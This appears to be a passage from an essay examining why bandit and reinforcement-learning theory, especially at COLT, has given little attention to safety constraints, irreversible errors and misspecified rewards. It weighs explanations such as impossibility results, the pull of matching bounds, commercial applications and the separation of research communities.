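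Textbooks also give safety little space. Of the 38 chapters in *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, seven cover lower bounds or the tools for proving them, and none covers constraints, irreversible errors or wrong rewards. The index has no entry for safety or catastrophe, and its one entry for "misspecified" refers to linear models that don't quite fit.

Slivkins devotes one of eleven chapters to a kind of constraint called "bandits with knapsacks". Each action uses up some of a limited supply, such as stock or advertising money, and the learner has to stop when the supply runs out. Running out is irreversible, but the learner knows its budget and can watch it shrink, whereas the doctor with two untested drugs has no warning. Slivkins chose topics that seemed important and "teachable", and preferred elementary proofs to the strongest results.

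Constraints have a small, steady literature, but the other two subjects are nearly absent from the conference and the textbooks. An explanation has to account for both this difference and the low numbers overall.

### No agreed way around the impossibility

Plaut and colleagues suggest that theoretical work on irreversible costs may remain limited because it is unclear how to model a learner finding out about a new action without trying it. Cohen and colleagues complain that much of the field "assumes away the problem", but concede that their own results partly justify this by showing how poor a learner's prospects are when there are traps.

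Impossibility results can't be the whole explanation, because theorists have worked around them in ordinary online learning. An unrestricted adversary defeats every learner there too, so theorists restricted the adversary. One restriction, called smoothness, limits how heavily the adversary can concentrate its choices on a few inputs. It makes many otherwise impossible problems solvable, and it has become popular enough that the word "smoothed" appears in five COLT titles from 2023 and 2024. Plaut and colleagues also rely on it.

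Theorists who work on irreversible errors start from different assumptions. Kosoy assumes a short list of hypotheses and a mentor who never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues assume a measure of distance under which similar situations call for similar actions. Maillard and colleagues let the learner ask for rollouts. A better bound under one of these assumptions doesn't improve on a bound under another, so these theorists have trouble building on each other's results.

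There are also very few results to build on. In 2024 Plaut and colleagues knew of only two theoretical papers on irreversibility that didn't use Bayesian inference. One was by Maillard and colleagues. The other, by Grinsztajn and colleagues in 2021, has the learner track the order in which states occur. If one state always comes before another, the learner infers that it can't get back from the second to the first. The paper gives theoretical grounds for this idea but no regret bound.

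In constrained MDPs, too, a learner that starts with no knowledge of safety can't avoid violations, but theorists who study zero violation mostly agree to assume resets, observed costs and a policy known to be safe with some margin. These assumptions are strong, as Plaut and colleagues say. But because theorists share them, Zuo and Stradi could take an existing algorithm in 2026 and prove a better bound for it in the same setting.

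This is an inference from one comparison. Still, of all the explanations it best fits the gap between constraints and irreversible errors.

### A score to improve on

Theorists know they have finished with a problem when its upper and lower bounds match, and until then the gap between the bounds shows how much is left to do. About 25 of the 191 paper titles at COLT 2026 contain "optimal", "tight" or "minimax", excluding those about optimal transport, which is a separate subject. Referees can check a claim of optimality much more easily than they can judge whether a new definition of catastrophe is a good one.

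A title doesn't reveal why a problem was chosen, so the influence of matching bounds on that choice is also an inference. Theorists settled the minimax rates for finite MDPs with the result that Zhang and colleagues presented at COLT 2024. If theorists had only been waiting for this before turning to safety, some sign of the turn might have appeared the next year. The reinforcement learning titles of 2025 are instead about average rewards, larger state spaces and the computing power that learning requires. This is consistent with the inference, but one year is a short time for a field to change direction.

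Safety problems can have matching upper and lower bounds too. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound for conservative bandits in 2016, and Zuo and Stradi have one for constrained MDPs. The appeal of matching bounds may therefore help explain why irreversible errors received less attention than constraints, but it doesn't explain why work on constraints remained a small field.

### Where mistakes were cheap

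Technology companies use bandit algorithms to choose adverts, recommend news and set prices. A badly chosen advert loses a click, and the next visitor arrives a moment later. Programs that learn to play games can lose a million times and start again. The theory's first question came from medicine, but Robertson and colleagues found that trials that use earlier patients' results to assign treatments are still rare.

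Google Scholar returns fewer than 1,000 results for the phrase "bandit algorithm" from 2001 to 2005, about 2,700 from 2006 to 2010 and about 7,000 from 2011 to 2015. More commerce moved online over the same period, which suggests but doesn't prove a connection.

The constraints that theorists did study are better evidence, because many of them come from business. One COLT paper on budgets is about automated bidders for advertising space, which must stay within a budget and earn a minimum return on their spending. Slivkins's chapter on knapsacks generalizes the problem of pricing goods when stock is limited. Slivkins also co-wrote two of the eight COLT papers on constraints or budgets.

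Language models changed the applications of reinforcement learning within a few years. Companies began to train them with learned reward models, and errors in the reward models became an everyday engineering problem. If applications steer theory, theorists should have become interested in wrong rewards soon afterwards, and some did. Huang, Block and colleagues published their analysis of best-of-n sampling in 2025, and Block returned to the subject with Sriraman at COLT a year later. COLT's *Conference Program* for 2026 also lists the second workshop on the foundations of post-training, the stage of training in which developers use reward models.

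Nothing comparable has happened with irreversible errors. Coding agents that can delete a company's live data may eventually lead more theorists to study them, but the 2026 paper titles show no sign of this.

### The reward as part of the problem statement

The definition of an MDP includes a reward function, so a theorist who states a problem in the usual way assumes that the reward is right, probably without thinking about it.

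Rewards that the learner can't see are a real obstacle, but a smaller one than they seem, because the theory has ways of handling them. *Bandit Algorithms* has a chapter on partial monitoring, where the learner never observes its losses but receives some other signal, and knows in advance which signal and which loss each action produces in each possible situation. Theorists sort these games into trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. In a hopeless game, the learner can't work out from the signals which of two actions is better, however long it plays, and its regret is linear. The mirror-image environments of Everitt and colleagues, in which the learner observes the same rewards whichever arm is truly better, are hopeless in this sense.

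COLT 2024 also included a paper on "reward-agnostic exploration", where the learner gathers its data before anyone tells it the reward. Theorists are evidently willing to study learners that don't see the reward, but they then need either a known link between what the learner sees and what the designers want, or a correct reward at the end. Nobody has written down either of these when a reward is misspecified.

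*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) attempts to fit this problem into learning theory. Its framework, Aligned-PAC, represents what the designers want by a family of proxies, each with its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for an acceptable loss. The learner sees some of the proxies, and the theorist asks how many it must see to do well on the rest. For a spinal implant, one proxy might be pain after six weeks in young patients, and another might be the ability to walk after a year in old ones.

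If every proxy in the family covers only the first year, adding more such proxies won't protect a patient whose implant fails in the second. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees depend on how well the family represents the intended objective, and that somebody still has to specify meaningful requirements.

That concession supports a common defence of the theorists, that a theorem may not be able to settle which reward to choose. A theorem can show what follows from a choice of reward, or how many requirements a learner needs to see. It can't determine whether a year of follow-up is enough, because that depends on what happens to implants and on what patients care about. But this defence doesn't explain why so few theorists studied what happens after somebody chooses a bad reward. The results of Everitt, Skalse, Huang and their colleagues show that theorems about this are possible.

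### Two communities that share members

Much of the work on safety came from people outside learning theory. Abbeel and Krause, who worked on the Mars rover problems, are known for robotics and learning in physical systems. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a scholarship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. In 2018, Kosoy published a research agenda that applies learning theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. It appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where few learning theorists would have come across it.

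The careers of some leading theorists suggest that safety's minority status wasn't simply due to theorists and safety researchers not reading each other. Lattimore and Szepesvári co-wrote *Conservative Bandits* four years before their textbook omitted the subject from its chapters and index. Lattimore and Hutter also wrote the definitions of asymptotic optimality used in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about the dangers of exploring. In 2026 Lattimore co-edited the COLT proceedings.

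The venues weren't fully separate either. The SafeOpt and UCBVI papers, *Conservative Bandits*, and Moldovan and Abbeel's paper all appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a general conference. COLT expressed support for "an inclusive view of learning theory" in its 2024 *Call for Papers*, although that isn't evidence of what its reviewers accept.

Funding could still have steered researchers towards one kind of problem or the other. Cohen and colleagues' acknowledgement is weak evidence of this, especially since they also thank the Australian Research Council, a public funder of ordinary science. The separation between research communities may have slowed the spread of ideas such as Kosoy's, but it can't explain why theorists who knew about safe exploration, and had contributed to it, treated it as a side topic.

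### The case for the usual priorities

The neglect of safety may need less explanation than critics think. Regret counts harm done during learning, and in the continuing setting it includes the full loss from a trap, a state from which the learner cannot recover. Theorists exclude traps because, if they were allowed, regret would grow linearly for every learner and could not be used to choose between algorithms.

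Simple models also come first in most sciences, and later work on safety depended on them. Conservative UCB and CUCRL2 add budget tests to standard optimistic algorithms, and the mentor algorithm of Plaut and colleagues uses Hedge. Plaut and colleagues say their result shows that a class of policies that is learnable when there is no catastrophic risk is also learnable when there is, if the agent can ask for help. Proving this required first working out what is learnable in the ordinary case.

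This is a good reason for the order of the work, but a weaker one for how long it took. Moldovan and Abbeel made their complaint about forgivable mistakes in 2012, two years after the UCRL2 paper. Plaut and colleagues made much the same complaint twelve years later. Cohen and colleagues accept that simplifying assumptions usually prepare theorists for harder cases, but think this one may have led the field "entirely astray".

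### Alignment researchers at COLT

The clearest sign of change is who attends COLT. Appel and Kosoy published *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* there in 2025. In 2026 Kosoy spoke there about *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), in the same session as a paper by Stradi and colleagues on bandits with constraints. Kosoy thanks Shay Moran, an author of six other papers at that year's conference, for suggestions, including to look at "apple tasting", a problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it.

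In Kosoy's first COLT paper, the model can leave part of the environment's behaviour unspecified, and the learner must do well whatever that behaviour turns out to be. In the second, the learner can give several predictions at once. Both papers could matter for safety, since a learner in the real world will never have a complete model of it, but neither is about traps or wrong rewards. So far, only the most general part of the alignment agenda has appeared at COLT, and that part is also the closest to what COLT already published. Judging by their titles, no COLT papers follow up Kosoy's 2019 work on delegation.

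Some of the agenda's vocabulary is spreading. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites five works by Kosoy, including the 2018 agenda and its 2023 update, alongside papers from COLT. Theorists who have taken up safety are easier to find outside COLT. Van Roy, for example, is best known for work on bandits and Thompson sampling, and he co-authored the definition of catastrophic performance.

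Established theorists have also begun to talk about high stakes. In the abstract of an invited talk at COLT 2026, Maria-Florina Balcan called the need for theoretical foundations "more pressing than ever before", because AI systems now operate in high-stakes domains. The abstract covers the learnability of complex objects, automatic algorithm tuning and learning in the presence of other learners, but doesn't mention irreversible errors.

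AI systems that write proofs could change the incentives further. If they make known bounds easier to improve, theorists may spend more of their time deciding which assumptions are worth proving theorems under. That could help work on irreversible errors, which a lack of agreed assumptions has held back. This is still a guess, and COLT titles up to the summer of 2026 show no such shift.
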